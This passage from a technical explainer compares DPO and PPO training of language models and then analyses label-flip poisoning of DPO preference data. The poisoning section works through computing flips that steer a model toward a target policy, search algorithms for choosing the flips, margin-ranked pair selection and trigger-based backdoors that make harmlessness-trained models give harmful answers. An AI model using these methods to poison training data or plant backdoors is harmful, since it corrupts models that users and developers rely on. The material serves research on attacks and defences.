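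*Olmo 3* (2025) describes a newer open model that keeps the DPO stage but builds its pairs differently. Training the model to imitate a set of good answers no longer improved it, but its developers found that the same answers helped when they paired each with a much worse one. This approach, called delta learning, relies on the gap in quality between the two answers, so neither has to be excellent. A model with 32 billion parameters generates the good answers, and a model from the same family with 0.6 billion generates the bad ones. The developers assume that the larger model's answer is better, so no one has to compare the two.

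According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), Olmo 3's DPO data contains 125,000 of these pairs, another 125,000 that a GPT model judged, and 10,000 drawn from longer conversations. DPO more than doubled the rate at which the 7-billion-parameter model agreed sycophantically with users, and the higher rate persisted through the reinforcement learning that followed. Nobody had tampered with this data, but the finding matters for poisoning because it means that later training won't necessarily remove a habit a model learns from its preference pairs.

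Other developers have reused the Olmo 3 pairs to train a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its sub-networks (*Instella-MoE Technical Report*, 2026). Their first DPO run converged normally but lowered the model's benchmark accuracy, although the same recipe had not done this to a conventional model. They suspected the two mechanisms that spread work evenly among the sub-networks, because these had been set for the much higher learning rates of earlier stages. After they switched both off, DPO improved the model's answers and preserved its reasoning.

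Mellum 2, another open model from 2026, goes directly from supervised fine-tuning to reinforcement learning. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that a program can check whether the answer to each prompt in this last stage is correct, so the developers didn't need a reward model, whose errors might have swamped the training signal. They used a variant of GRPO, which doesn't need a value model either.

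*Rufus-Air* (2026) used reinforcement learning for open-ended questions as well as for tasks with checkable answers. Its developers considered DPO but rejected it because they wanted to reward the model's own current answers instead of training on a fixed dataset. They took their prompts from HH-RLHF, ignored its labels, and scored the answers with an existing public reward model. In 2023, DPO saved developers a lot of work by removing the need to train a reward model. Now they can sometimes download one, just as they download preference pairs. A team that already runs reinforcement learning on checkable tasks also has the software for generating answers during training, so DPO probably saves it less work than it saved the developers of Zephyr.

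These models show that developers still disagree about whether to include a DPO stage, but the sample is too small to estimate how many include one. The evidence on closed models is even weaker. OpenAI documented its use of PPO for InstructGPT in 2022, and Liu and colleagues credit RLHF with aligning ChatGPT and Claude, but neither fact establishes which algorithm the makers of these models use today or whether they use DPO at all.

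## Is DPO more stable than PPO, and does it train as good a model?

DPO trains more smoothly than PPO, but the finished models are usually no better and tend to be worse at coding. In the 2023 paper that introduced DPO, it matched or beat PPO in three experiments. But PPO did better in two 2024 comparisons on larger models, narrowly on chat and clearly on code. Part of PPO's advantage seems to come from training on answers that the current model has just written. DPO can use such answers too, but it then loses much of its simplicity.

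### What "stable" means

People call a training method stable for at least three reasons: its loss falls smoothly, its results change little when its settings change, or the trained model behaves well on prompts and answers unlike its training data. A method can have any one of these properties without the others.

DPO's loss normally falls smoothly. Each step computes a classification loss on fixed pairs, so DPO avoids the randomness of freshly sampled answers and has no value model to update as the policy changes. Rafailov and colleagues attribute part of PPO's instability to the normalising term $Z$, which cancels in DPO. Leaving $Z$ out of PPO's rewards doesn't change which model is best, but it can make the updates vary a lot from one sampled answer to the next. A value model can correct for this, but it can be hard to train.

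Ivison and colleagues had this trouble when they sped up PPO by generating answers to 512 prompts at a time. They computed the probabilities and value estimates once for the whole batch, so these were slightly out of date by the time the later updates used them. This severely destabilised training, because the value model wasn't learning fast enough. Recomputing the probabilities and estimates for each small batch fixed the problem. They also found that training for more than one pass over the prompts sometimes made a run collapse entirely.

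A falling loss doesn't guarantee a good model, though. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) trained a model with DPO to refuse unsafe requests. The loss fell, but the model ended up refusing far fewer of them than before training.

The evidence on settings is less favourable to DPO than its reputation suggests. Rafailov and colleagues hardly tuned beta and still got good results, but the Tülu 3 team's scores with length-normalised DPO varied by more than ten points with the settings. PPO can vary even more. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, used PPO to train a 34-billion-parameter model on programming problems, and added three changes one at a time:

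| Training | Introductory problems solved within five attempts |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 38.6% |
| PPO with a batch size of 64 | 18.0% |
| + rescaled advantages | 38.1% |
| + larger batches | 42.3% |
| + slowly updated reference model | 44.4% |

An advantage is the difference between how well an answer turned out and the value model's estimate. A developer who stopped at the second row would have concluded that PPO ruins coding models. On a dialogue task, the same three changes raised the average score from an independent reward model only slightly, from 0.706 to 0.718.

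PPO, unlike DPO, also requires choosing which prompts the model should practise on. When Ivison and colleagues replaced some general prompts with maths and coding ones, the average score of a model based on Llama 2 fell from 62.8 to 62.4. The score of a model based on Llama 3 fell from 65.8 to 58.9, which is lower than before PPO training.

DPO's most likely weakness is its behaviour outside the training data, because its loss ignores answers that the preference pairs don't cover. Experimental results differ on how much this matters in practice.

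### The original experiments

Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with PPO on film reviews, summaries and dialogue.

In the film review task, GPT-2 Large had to continue the opening of a review to make it positive. A sentiment classifier labelled the preference pairs and also served as the true reward, so the researchers could measure success exactly. They made 22 training runs across several methods, varying how closely each kept the model to the reference model, and tested each run every 100 steps. DPO achieved a higher reward than PPO at any given distance from the reference model.

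DPO even beat a version of PPO that received the classifier's own scores, so a faulty reward model can't explain why PPO did worse here. Both methods optimise the same objective, and PPO probably optimised it less well. The team tuned this PPO beyond the public implementation, but the later coding results show that a few more changes can make a large difference.

The summarisation test used GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, trained on human comparisons of Reddit summaries. GPT-4 compared each model's summaries with ones written by people. At a sampling temperature of 0, where the model always picks its most probable next word, DPO won 61% of these comparisons and PPO won 57%. At higher temperatures, which add randomness, PPO's performance could fall to that of the original GPT-J, while DPO's fell much less.

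In a direct comparison, people preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. With 272 responses, the standard error is about 3 percentage points, so the preference is probably real but modest. GPT-4's choices in the same comparison depended on the prompt. It chose DPO 47% of the time when the prompt asked only which summary better covered the important points, and 54% of the time when the prompt also mentioned conciseness. The team used the second prompt for their main results because GPT-4 favored long, repetitive summaries more than people did.

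When the Reddit-trained models summarised news articles, DPO's summaries beat the reference summaries 36% of the time, compared with 26% for PPO's. This is evidence that DPO can cope with unfamiliar prompts, although the task was still summarisation.

The dialogue experiment didn't really compare DPO with PPO. The researchers trained the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia with DPO on HH-RLHF. They found a public PPO model, but couldn't get it to outperform the base Pythia. As a rough stand-in for PPO, they had a fine-tuned model write 128 answers to each prompt and used a reward model to pick the best. DPO did as well or better. This is a strong result for a method that takes little compute, but it doesn't show that DPO beats a working PPO model on dialogue.

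### Better-tuned PPO

Xu and colleagues used the same HH-RLHF dialogue data, but their PPO model worked. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 with DPO and with PPO, then had GPT-4 compare the answers. PPO won 42% of the comparisons, lost 30% and tied 28%.

Xu and colleagues also trained models to be safe and helpful on SafeRLHF, a dataset that labels each answer as safe or unsafe. Starting from a model fine-tuned on general instructions, PPO produced safe answers 99.5% of the time and DPO only 55.4%. They attribute much of this gap to a mismatch between the starting model and the preference data. When they first fine-tuned the model on safe answers from SafeRLHF, DPO's rate rose to 71.8%. When they also removed the pairs whose answers were both safe or both unsafe, it reached 95.8%, though this model was less helpful than PPO's.

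The largest gaps were on code. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, the 34-billion-parameter model solved 15.2% after supervised fine-tuning and 22.4% after PPO. After DPO it solved none and often wrote meaningless fragments. This DPO run used correct and incorrect programs from the dataset rather than the model's own. PPO got its rewards directly from test cases instead of a reward model, so the result is better evidence for reinforcement learning on checkable rewards than for PPO-based RLHF.

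Xu and colleagues slightly overstate their results when they claim that PPO surpassed the other methods in every case. With Llama 1 on SafeRLHF, a version of DPO that repeatedly collected new pairs produced safe answers 100% of the time, compared with 98.6% for PPO. On introductory programming problems, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 29.4% after PPO and 30.0% after supervised fine-tuning alone.

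They also argue theoretically that DPO can go wrong where PPO can't. Suppose there are three possible answers, and the reference model gives the first two a probability of 50% each and the third zero. The dataset has one pair, in which the first answer is preferred to the second. DPO's loss reaches its minimum whenever the model gives the second answer zero probability, even if it gives the third 90%. PPO would never choose the third answer, because the KL penalty would be infinite.

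The example depends on that exact zero, which ordinary language models never produce. If the third answer had a tiny probability instead, a reward model that wrongly gave it an enormous score could lead PPO to nearly the same result. This is consistent with the proof by Swamy and colleagues that both methods have the same set of optimal solutions. PPO's penalty still gives some protection in practice. In a small simulation with eight prompts and eight answers, DPO raised the probability of one answer that the data didn't cover from 0.11 to 0.23, while PPO kept such answers improbable.

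Ivison and colleagues ran the most controlled comparison. They trained the same 13-billion-parameter model with both methods on five datasets, and gave both methods exactly the same labelled pairs. These are the average scores on 11 benchmarks:

| Preference data | DPO | PPO | PPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | 0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 54.7 | 55.9 | 1.2 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | 0.1 |
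| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | 0.3 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | 1.2 |

PPO scored higher than DPO every time, by 0.7 points on average. The choice of data mattered far more, since DPO's score differed by 6.3 points between the worst dataset and the best.

PPO was better at coding on all five datasets, by 2.9 points on average. The average differences in safety and truthfulness came largely from single datasets. PPO led by 2.3 points on safety because of Chatbot Arena, where it scored 79.4 and DPO 67.3. On the other four datasets, DPO was very slightly safer. DPO led by 2.5 points on truthfulness, largely because of an 8-point lead on Nectar. PPO-trained models were far more likely to write out their reasoning on maths problems, which may explain why PPO was better at reasoning on average.

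PPO can also benefit from a better reward model, though less than one might expect. Replacing the 13-billion-parameter reward model with one of 70 billion raised the average from 62.2 to 62.8, mostly through a gain in maths. With Llama 3 8B, DPO scored 64.1, PPO 64.9, and PPO with the larger reward model 65.8. (Ivison and colleagues write at one point that DPO did better in the Llama 3 experiments, but their own scores show this only for the run with the altered prompts.)

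### Why fresh answers help

PPO differs from DPO in several ways, so these comparisons can't show which difference matters. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) isolated one of them, online versus offline training, in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. They used the IPO loss for both kinds of training. It is related to DPO's loss but aims for a fixed gap between the two answers. The offline model learned from a fixed set of pairs, while the online model kept generating new pairs, which a preference model trained on the original pairs then labelled.

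An 11-billion-parameter model replaced human judges, and the models being trained had 770 million parameters. On all four datasets, online training reached higher peak quality than offline training, and it generally gave better answers at the same distance from the starting model. The team had tried many more settings for offline training, so poor tuning probably doesn't explain its worse results.

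Online training may have done better because it uses a wider range of answers. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run, shuffled them, and used them for offline training. This closed much of the gap on Chatbot Arena but hardly helped on the other three datasets. Heavy shuffling made the results worse but light shuffling did not, so the answers don't have to come from exactly the current model.

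The quality of the original answers was not the problem either. When a fully trained online model wrote all the pairs, the offline model improved only slightly on its starting point. Pairs that resembled the starting model's own answers worked better. This suggests that a model learns most from comparisons between answers it might give at that stage of training.

Tang and colleagues also found that models that rank answers better don't necessarily write better ones. The offline models ranked 60–70% of the dataset's pairs correctly. The online models ranked fewer than half correctly but wrote better answers. A developer who chose between DPO models by their ranking accuracy could therefore pick one that writes worse answers.

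DPO can get some of this benefit through repeated rounds, a method known as iterative DPO. In each round, the current model writes new answers, a reward model labels them, and the model trained on them becomes the next reference model. When Xu and colleagues tried this on SafeRLHF, the rate of safe answers rose to 86.7% after one round and 99.7% after two. On HH-RLHF, the average score from the independent reward model was 0.611 for ordinary DPO, 0.678 for iterative DPO and 0.718 for PPO.

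On CodeContests, iterative DPO solved only 3.2% of problems, more than ordinary DPO but far fewer than the model solved without preference training. It also requires a reward model and the slow step of generating answers, both of which ordinary DPO avoids.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

The 2025 Reddit experiment by Swamy and colleagues also favoured fresh pairs. More recent comparisons of DPO and PPO themselves are less conclusive. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) applied several methods to small models and scored them on eight kinds of task. SmolLM-3B averaged 4.84 before training, 4.94 after PPO and 4.70 after DPO. Llama-3.2-3B averaged 6.33 before training, 6.23 after PPO and 6.45 after DPO. Each method made one model slightly better and the other slightly worse, and differences this small are weak evidence for either method.

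*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) recommends PPO over DPO when the preference data cover too few kinds of answer and the developer can afford four to eight times the training cost. That advice is reasonable, but the review also cites Ivison and colleagues as showing that DPO can match PPO when the data are good. Their results don't support this, because PPO's lead was as large on UltraFeedback, their best dataset, as on any other.

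Improved versions of DPO haven't performed much better either. The constrained method that Yang, Zhang and colleagues propose won 25.15% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, compared with 24.60% for ordinary DPO. Its lead was larger on the harder Arena-Hard benchmark, at 3.7 points. Its answers on AlpacaEval 2 were about as long on average as ordinary DPO's.

### When the chosen answer becomes less likely

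DPO can make the chosen answer less probable along with the rejected one, even as the loss falls. Razin and colleagues call this likelihood displacement. It is common. *DPO-Shift* (2025), for example, found that both answers became much less probable on test data after DPO.

Razin and colleagues trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer the one-word answer "No" to "Never" on a single prompt that asked whether it agreed with a statement. The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" became much more likely. The loss could still fall as long as the probability of "Never" fell by a larger factor. For example, if "Never" became 1,000 times less likely while "No" became 85 times less likely, the margin at a beta of 0.1 would be 0.25, and the loss would fall from 0.69 to 0.58.

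This happens because a language model represents each word as a list of numbers (a vector), and scores each possible next word by how well its vector matches the model's current internal state. Training on the pair pushes this state in the direction of the vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never". The subtraction cancels whatever the two words have in common, including much of what makes them both negative.

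A made-up example with two numbers per word shows the effect. Let "No" be (−2, 1), "Never" (−3, −1) and "Yes" (2, 1), where the first number is roughly how affirmative the word is. "No" minus "Never" is (1, 2). Adding this difference to the model's internal state changes the score of "No" by 0, of "Never" by −5 and of "Yes" by +4. The score of "No" has risen relative to "Never", as intended, but "Yes" has gained the most. Real models are more complicated because training also adjusts the word vectors.

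Displacement is often harmless. When Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but much of the lost probability went to other spellings such as "yes". In the experiments by Tang and colleagues, the dataset's chosen answers became less likely even in the online runs that produced the best answers. A model may be shifting probability to answers that are better than the chosen one. Razin and colleagues accept that this may often happen in general instruction-following, where DPO has a good record.

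Safety training is a worse case. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused 74.4% of a set of unsafe requests, wrote two answers to each. A judge model ranked refusals above other answers. For over 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so most pairs taught the model to prefer one refusal to another. After DPO, Llama's refusal rate fell to 33.4%. Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%.

These were the model's own fresh answers, so training on such answers doesn't prevent displacement, even though it helped in the online experiments. It may even encourage displacement, because a model that already behaves consistently will tend to write two similar answers. This could also explain why Xu and colleagues got safer models by removing pairs whose answers were both safe or both unsafe.

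To find the pairs responsible, Razin and colleagues define a similarity score. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the model's internal states as it reads the chosen answer, and $H_l$ the same sum for the rejected one. The score is

$$\langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \lVert H_w \rVert^2$$

A preference pair has a high similarity score when the model represents its two answers in similar ways. In training runs on groups of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, the groups with higher scores caused larger falls in the chosen answers' probability, while those with low scores made the chosen answers more likely. Differences in wording between the two answers didn't predict this.

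Developers can fix displacement through the loss or through the data. The usual change to the loss is an added likelihood term:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} - \lambda \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the strength of the new term, which raises the loss whenever the chosen answer becomes less likely. In the refusal experiment, adding the term prevented the drop in refusals. Filtering the data to the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores raised refusal rates more than the added term did. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but above that the refusal rate fell again. Getting these results therefore meant discarding at least 85% of the pairs, which would waste most of the money a team had spent on labeling them.

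### Training for too long

When no label in the data contradicts a preference, DPO can always lower its loss by widening the gap between the two answers' probabilities. In the three-answer example from Xu and colleagues, if $a$ is the probability of the chosen answer and $b$ that of the rejected one, the loss is $\log(1 + (b/a)^\beta)$. With beta at 0.1, the loss is still 0.095 when the chosen answer is ten billion times as likely as the rejected one, so training continues to push them apart. Raising beta makes the loss shrink sooner, but no finite gap minimizes it.

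A reward model trained on that pair has the same tendency because it uses the same loss, but its scores are fixed and finite once training stops. PPO then maximizes those scores minus the KL penalty, which gives a definite optimum. DPO has no separate second stage in which the penalty could limit this tendency.

More training can therefore make a DPO model worse, as it can with PPO. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied this effect, called over-optimisation, in RLHF by using a fixed reward model in place of human judges. They fitted a second reward model to the first one's labels and trained a language model against the second. Pushing the second model's score too high can lower the score from the first, because the second is an imperfect copy.

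Over-optimisation can still occur without a reward model, because a finite set of preference pairs is also an imperfect guide to what people prefer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found it in DPO, IPO and SLiC, another direct method, with models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, quality rose and then fell as models moved further from their starting point, both online and offline. Rafailov and colleagues had already wondered whether a slight decline late in training in their dialogue results was an early sign of over-optimisation.

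Stopping training early may help. In the Tülu 3 tests, one pass over the data scored higher than three at one combination of settings. But it is hard to know when to stop, because the training loss keeps falling past the best point and different tests can disagree. When Ivison and colleagues trained longer with PPO, scores on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval kept improving while scores on maths and on following precise instructions fell. Early stopping also does not close the gap with online training, since Tang and colleagues found that the best results from offline models were lower than the best from online models.

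### Longer answers

DPO also tends to make answers longer. An answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so small changes add up to more in a long answer. If training changes each token's log-probability by 0.05, the total change is 10 for a 200-token answer and 2.5 for a 50-token one. When the chosen answer is the longer one, small changes across its tokens can lower the loss a good deal, even if the labeller didn't prefer it for the extra words.

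*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) proposes a version of DPO that reduces the influence of length on an answer's likelihood. It made answers 10–40% shorter and improved performance, especially on reasoning. The Tülu 3 team addressed the same problem more simply, by dividing by the number of tokens. PPO can have this problem too, because a language model trained with a reward model that favours long answers will learn to write them. Automatic judges can hide the problem in either method. GPT-4's preference for long summaries was enough to change which method won the original comparison between DPO and PPO.

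## What does a poisoned pair do to a DPO model?

DPO applies the same loss to honest and flipped pairs. Flipping a pair's label removes its push toward the better answer and adds a push toward the worse one. In a log-linear policy, the simplified model used in many proofs, the combined effect is a fixed quantity, so an attacker can calculate it before training and choose flips whose effects add up to the result they want. Real networks are less predictable, but much of the same reasoning applies.

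### One flipped pair

The worked pair from earlier had a margin of 0.5 with beta at 0.1. Suppose an attacker had swapped its two labels. The model's probabilities are the same, but the sign of the margin changes:

| | Honest label | Flipped label |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Loss | 0.474 | 0.974 |
| Weight | 0.378 | 0.622 |
| Effect of the next update | favours the better answer | favours the worse answer |

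The flipped pair gets more weight than the honest one did, because DPO gives more weight to pairs that the model ranks wrongly.

The two weights add up to 1, and they do so at any margin. At a margin of 5, the honest label has a weight of only 0.007, so deleting the pair would barely change the next update, while flipping it adds a push with a weight of 0.993. At a margin of −2, the honest label has a weight of 0.881 and the flipped one 0.119, so most of the damage comes from losing the honest label. Either way, the flip changes the pair's gradient by

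$$\beta \big( \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) \big)$$

where $y_w$ is the answer that the honest label marked as chosen. The margin has dropped out of the formula.

### A shift that stays the same throughout training

In a log-linear policy, training changes only the weights $\theta$ on each answer's fixed features $\psi(x, y)$. The difference between two answers' log-probabilities is then a weighted sum of the differences in their features. This makes the expression in brackets above equal to $v = \psi(x, y_w) - \psi(x, y_l)$, which doesn't depend on $\theta$. Yang and colleagues state the result as a theorem in their paper on label flipping: for every value of $\theta$,

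$$\nabla \ell^{\text{flip}}(\theta) - \nabla \ell(\theta) = \beta v$$

Suppose answers have just two features, specificity and friendliness. The six-minute egg answer scores 0.8 and 0.1, and the vague one 0.2 and 0.3, so $v$ is (0.6, −0.2). With beta at 0.1, flipping the pair shifts the gradient by (0.06, −0.02). Training moves against the gradient, so the flip pushes the weight on specificity down and the weight on friendliness up, by the same amounts in every update.

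Flipping the egg pair also affects pairs the attacker never touched, because all pairs share the same weights. If a question about rice has a specific chosen answer and a vague rejected one, the flip lowers that pair's margin too. The size of this effect depends on how closely the two pairs' feature differences align. A pair with a feature difference of (0.1, 0.3) would be at a right angle to the egg pair's difference, so the flip would have no direct effect on its margin.

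### Choosing flips that add up to a target

An attacker with a complete target policy wants training to stop at particular weights, $\theta^\dagger$. Training stops where the gradients of all the pairs cancel. At the target they don't cancel, because the honest data pull the model away from it. Call the total gradient of the clean loss at that point $g^\dagger$. The attacker needs a set of flips $F$ whose shifts cancel it:

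$$\sum_{i \in F} \beta v_i = -g^\dagger$$

The number of flips an attacker needs is easy to calculate for a single repeated comparison. Suppose the egg pair has 100 labels, split 62–38 in favour of the six-minute answer. As in the earlier example, training settles at a margin of about 0.5, and the attacker wants it to settle at −0.5. At −0.5, each of the 62 labels has a weight of 0.622 and each of the other 38 has a weight of 0.378, which leaves a net pull of about 24 toward the six-minute answer. Each flip reduces that pull by 1, so the attacker needs 24 flips, which turn the split into 38–62.

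With more features, the shifts must add up correctly along every feature at once. The attacker can use each pair only once, and only in the direction opposite to its existing label. Suppose the wanted total is (4, 3) and four pairs have shifts of (3, 1), (1, 2), (4, 2) and (−1, 2). The first two pairs add up to exactly that total. An attacker who started with the third pair, which comes closest on its own and misses by only 1, would fail because no combination that includes it adds up to (4, 3).

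The number of possible combinations of flips grows from 16 with four pairs to more than a trillion with 40. Even deciding whether a suitable set exists is NP-hard, according to Yang and colleagues, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly. For some targets, no such set exists. However, an attacker rarely needs an exact solution. The loss in the paper has a single minimum because it includes a quadratic penalty on the distance between the trained and reference weights. If the shifts add up to nearly the wanted total, the trained weights end up correspondingly close to the target.

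The theorem also gives a minimum number of flips. The paper assumes that each answer's feature list has a length of at most 1, so $v$ has a length of at most 2 and one flip can shift the gradient by at most $2\beta$. It follows that

$$|F| \ge \frac{\lVert g^\dagger \rVert}{2\beta}$$

If $g^\dagger$ has a length of 20 and beta is 0.1, the attacker needs at least 100 flips. The loss is a sum over pairs rather than an average, so the influence of the honest data grows with the dataset. The minimum number of flips is zero when the target is the policy that clean training would produce, and it generally rises as the target moves away from that policy.

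The number of flips an attack needs can be much higher than the bound, which assumes that every shift has the maximum length and points in the direction the attacker wants. A hundred shifts of length 1 add up to a length of 100 if they all point the same way, but only 10 if they are all at right angles. An attacker may therefore need fewer flips to move a model a long way if its dataset has many similar comparisons than if the comparisons are varied. Yang and colleagues use this to derive certificates that rule out any successful attack within a given number of flips.

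When an attack is possible, two proposed algorithms, the Binary-Aware Lattice Attack (BAL-A) and the Binary Matching Pursuit Attack (BMP-A), can search for the pairs to flip. One test used 50 pairs from Stanford Human Preferences, a public dataset. Seven were picked at random, and the algorithms were given the total shift that flipping those seven would cause. Both found all seven pairs in under a second.

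This shows that the search can be easy in practice, at least at this size, but the test guaranteed that a solution existed, and an attacker who starts from a policy they want has no such guarantee. In a larger test on 401 pairs, BMP-A made more mistakes when many of the pairs had similar shifts. Similar shifts add up well, but they make it harder to tell which pairs belong to the planted set. These mistakes may matter little to an attacker, who only needs flips that work. In the 50-pair experiments, policies trained on wrongly identified flips were nearly as close to the target as those trained on the right ones.

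### What changes in a real network

The weights on an honest label and its flipped version add up to 1 in any model trained with DPO. In a neural network, however, the direction of the shift from a flip depends on the current parameters, so a flip that pushes the model toward the attacker's goal early in training may push it elsewhere later.

An attacker could still calculate the shifts at the target parameters and look for flips that cancel the gradient there. This takes more computation, because each pair requires a pass through the network instead of a subtraction of two feature lists. It also guarantees less, because a network's loss can have many points where the gradient is zero, and training may settle at a different one. Even if the gradient at the target is tiny, the trained model may not be close to the target.

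The only experiment on this point is very small. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) trained a 272-parameter network on 6,000 pairs, using text representations from a frozen language model. With 30% of the labels flipped, the shifts at the target came within about 10% of the total needed.

They also ranked the pairs by the length of their shifts. At the start, the top 30% of the ranking contained 40.9% of the attacked pairs. When they recalculated the ranking during training, under four versions of their defence, the final share was between 41.5% and 45.8%. The shifts changed, but not enough to make the original ranking useless. They can change far more in a language model with billions of parameters, so the theorem is best treated as a guide to what flips do in such a model and not as a way to predict the result.

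### Why some pairs matter more than others

A flip has no effect in a log-linear policy if the two answers have identical features, since $v$ is then zero. In the main experiments of the later paper by Yang and colleagues, 35,256 of 160,000 pairs (22%) had zero impact. This figure depends on the language model that supplied the features, because two answers count as the same if the model represents them identically, even if their wording differs.

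Flipping a label only reverses the sign of $v$, so anyone with the data can calculate the length of a shift without knowing whether the label was flipped. The defences in that paper use this to remove or downweight the pairs with the longest shifts. But length only limits how much effect a flip can have, and the attacker also needs the shift to point in the right direction. In a targeted attack on the same dataset, 42% of the 48,000 pairs that BMP-A flipped were among the 48,000 with the longest shifts. Picking at random from the pairs with nonzero shifts would have given about 38%, so direction seems to have mattered more than length.

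A cleanly trained model gives an attacker information about direction. In a log-linear policy, a pair's margin is

$$\text{margin} = \beta v \cdot (\theta_{\text{clean}} - \theta_{\text{ref}})$$

The first part, $\beta v$, is the shift that a flip would cause. The part in brackets is how far clean training moved the weights from the reference model. If training had raised the weight on specificity by 10 and the weight on friendliness by 5, the egg pair would have a margin of 0.06 × 10 − 0.02 × 5 = 0.5. Flipping a pair with a large margin therefore pushes the weights strongly against what the model learned from the clean data.

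Pathmanathan and colleagues use the margins of a cleanly trained model to choose which pairs to flip, starting with the highest. (Their paper uses "DPO score" for the weight in one formula and for the margin in the text, but they rank pairs by the margin.) Choosing pairs this way made their backdoor attacks far more efficient than random poisoning. Flipping a pair raises the clean model's loss by exactly the pair's margin, so for a fixed number of flips, choosing the highest-margin pairs raises that loss the most.

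The attack's goal, making the model give harmful answers, also suited the method. The data came from the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, where the labels mostly train a model to avoid such answers.

Pathmanathan and colleagues also tried choosing the pairs whose gradients pointed most strongly along the average gradient of the clean data. This beat random poisoning but was less effective than ranking by margin. One possible reason is that gradients largely cancel at the end of clean training, so the direction of their average may not mean much. Spreading the flips across different topics didn't help either.

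The margin ranking also depends on which model the attacker uses to compute it. The rankings for Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B shared 22% of the pairs in their top 0.5%, or about 47 out of 212. That is far more than chance would produce, but Llama 2 7B's ranking had almost no overlap with either. This suggests that an attacker who guesses the wrong model will lose much of the advantage. But the comparison covers only the overlap between the lists, and a pair outside Gemma's top 0.5% might still do a lot of damage to Gemma.

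### Does a lower beta make poisoning easier?

The two sources seem to disagree about beta. Pathmanathan and colleagues ran backdoor attacks on Llama 2 7B and found that poisoning became stronger as they lowered beta. They explain that a lower beta lets the model move further from the reference model. But in the theorem, each flip shifts the gradient by $\beta v$, so lowering beta weakens each flip. Yang and colleagues conclude that an attacker may then need more flips to cancel a fixed $g^\dagger$.

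Both statements are correct, but they hold different things constant. The experiments fix the share of poisoned pairs and measure how badly the model behaves, while the theorem fixes the gradient that the flips have to cancel. In practice, that gradient also depends on beta because it comes from the DPO loss.

The 100 labels on the egg pair show what happens. Suppose the attacker wants the vague answer to gain 5 in log-probability on the six-minute one, compared with the reference model:

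| | Beta 0.01 | Beta 0.1 | Beta 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin at the target | −0.05 | −0.5 | −5 |
| Pull of the honest data there | 0.13 | 2.4 | 61 |
| Shift from one flip | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Flips needed | 13 | 24 | 61 |
| Flips needed if the pull stayed at 2.4 | 240 | 24 | 3 |

The last row matches the theorem paper's remark that a lower beta requires more flips. In the row above it, the pull of the honest data also changes with beta, and the trend reverses because lowering beta from 1 to 0.1 makes each flip ten times weaker but the opposing pull about 25 times weaker.

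The experiments correspond instead to holding the number of flips constant. With 24 flips, training settles at a margin of about −0.5 whatever the value of beta. At a beta of 1, that margin moves the two log-probabilities apart by only 0.5, which is hard to notice in the model's answers. At a beta of 0.1, it moves them apart by 5, and the ratio of the vague answer's probability to the other's becomes about 150 times what it was in the reference model.

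Weaker gradients could still protect a model if they slowed training so much that it stopped early. This probably made little difference in the Llama 2 experiments, because they used RMSprop, an optimiser that divides each update by the recent size of the gradients. Even if beta makes every gradient ten times smaller, the updates stay about the same size.

The theorem's remark could hold in practice in one case, where the quadratic penalty in Yang and colleagues' loss supplies most of the resistance. That penalty is separate from beta, so its part of $g^\dagger$ doesn't shrink when beta does, and a lower beta would then make the attack harder. Ordinary DPO has no such penalty, so a low beta should make poisoned labels more harmful. Raising beta would limit that harm, but it would also reduce what the model learns from honest labels by the same factor.

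### Why a trigger makes poisoning easier

Pathmanathan and colleagues found backdoor attacks much easier than attacks without a trigger. On Mistral 7B, a backdoor attack with randomly chosen pairs made the model more harmful than a non-backdoor attack with carefully selected ones, according to both GPT-4's harmfulness ratings and a clean reward model's scores. They report that models learn faster when a fixed pattern accompanies the poisoned pairs. They didn't test why, but DPO's loss suggests an explanation.

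Without a trigger, the poisoned pairs compete with clean ones. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 similar comparisons between a safe answer and a harmful one, and an attacker flips ten of them. The other 990 still favour the safe answer, and training settles at a margin of about 4.6 in its favour. At that margin, the model predicts that 99 labellers in 100 would prefer the safe answer, so the attack has almost no effect.

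Now suppose the attacker also adds a trigger to the ten poisoned prompts. None of the clean pairs contain the trigger, so they don't show which answer is preferred when it is present. The model can fit both the clean and the poisoned pairs by learning to prefer safe answers except when the trigger appears. For example, it could give safe answers an advantage of 4.6 on every prompt and subtract 9.2 on prompts with the trigger. All 1,000 pairs would then have a margin of 4.6 in favour of their recorded label.

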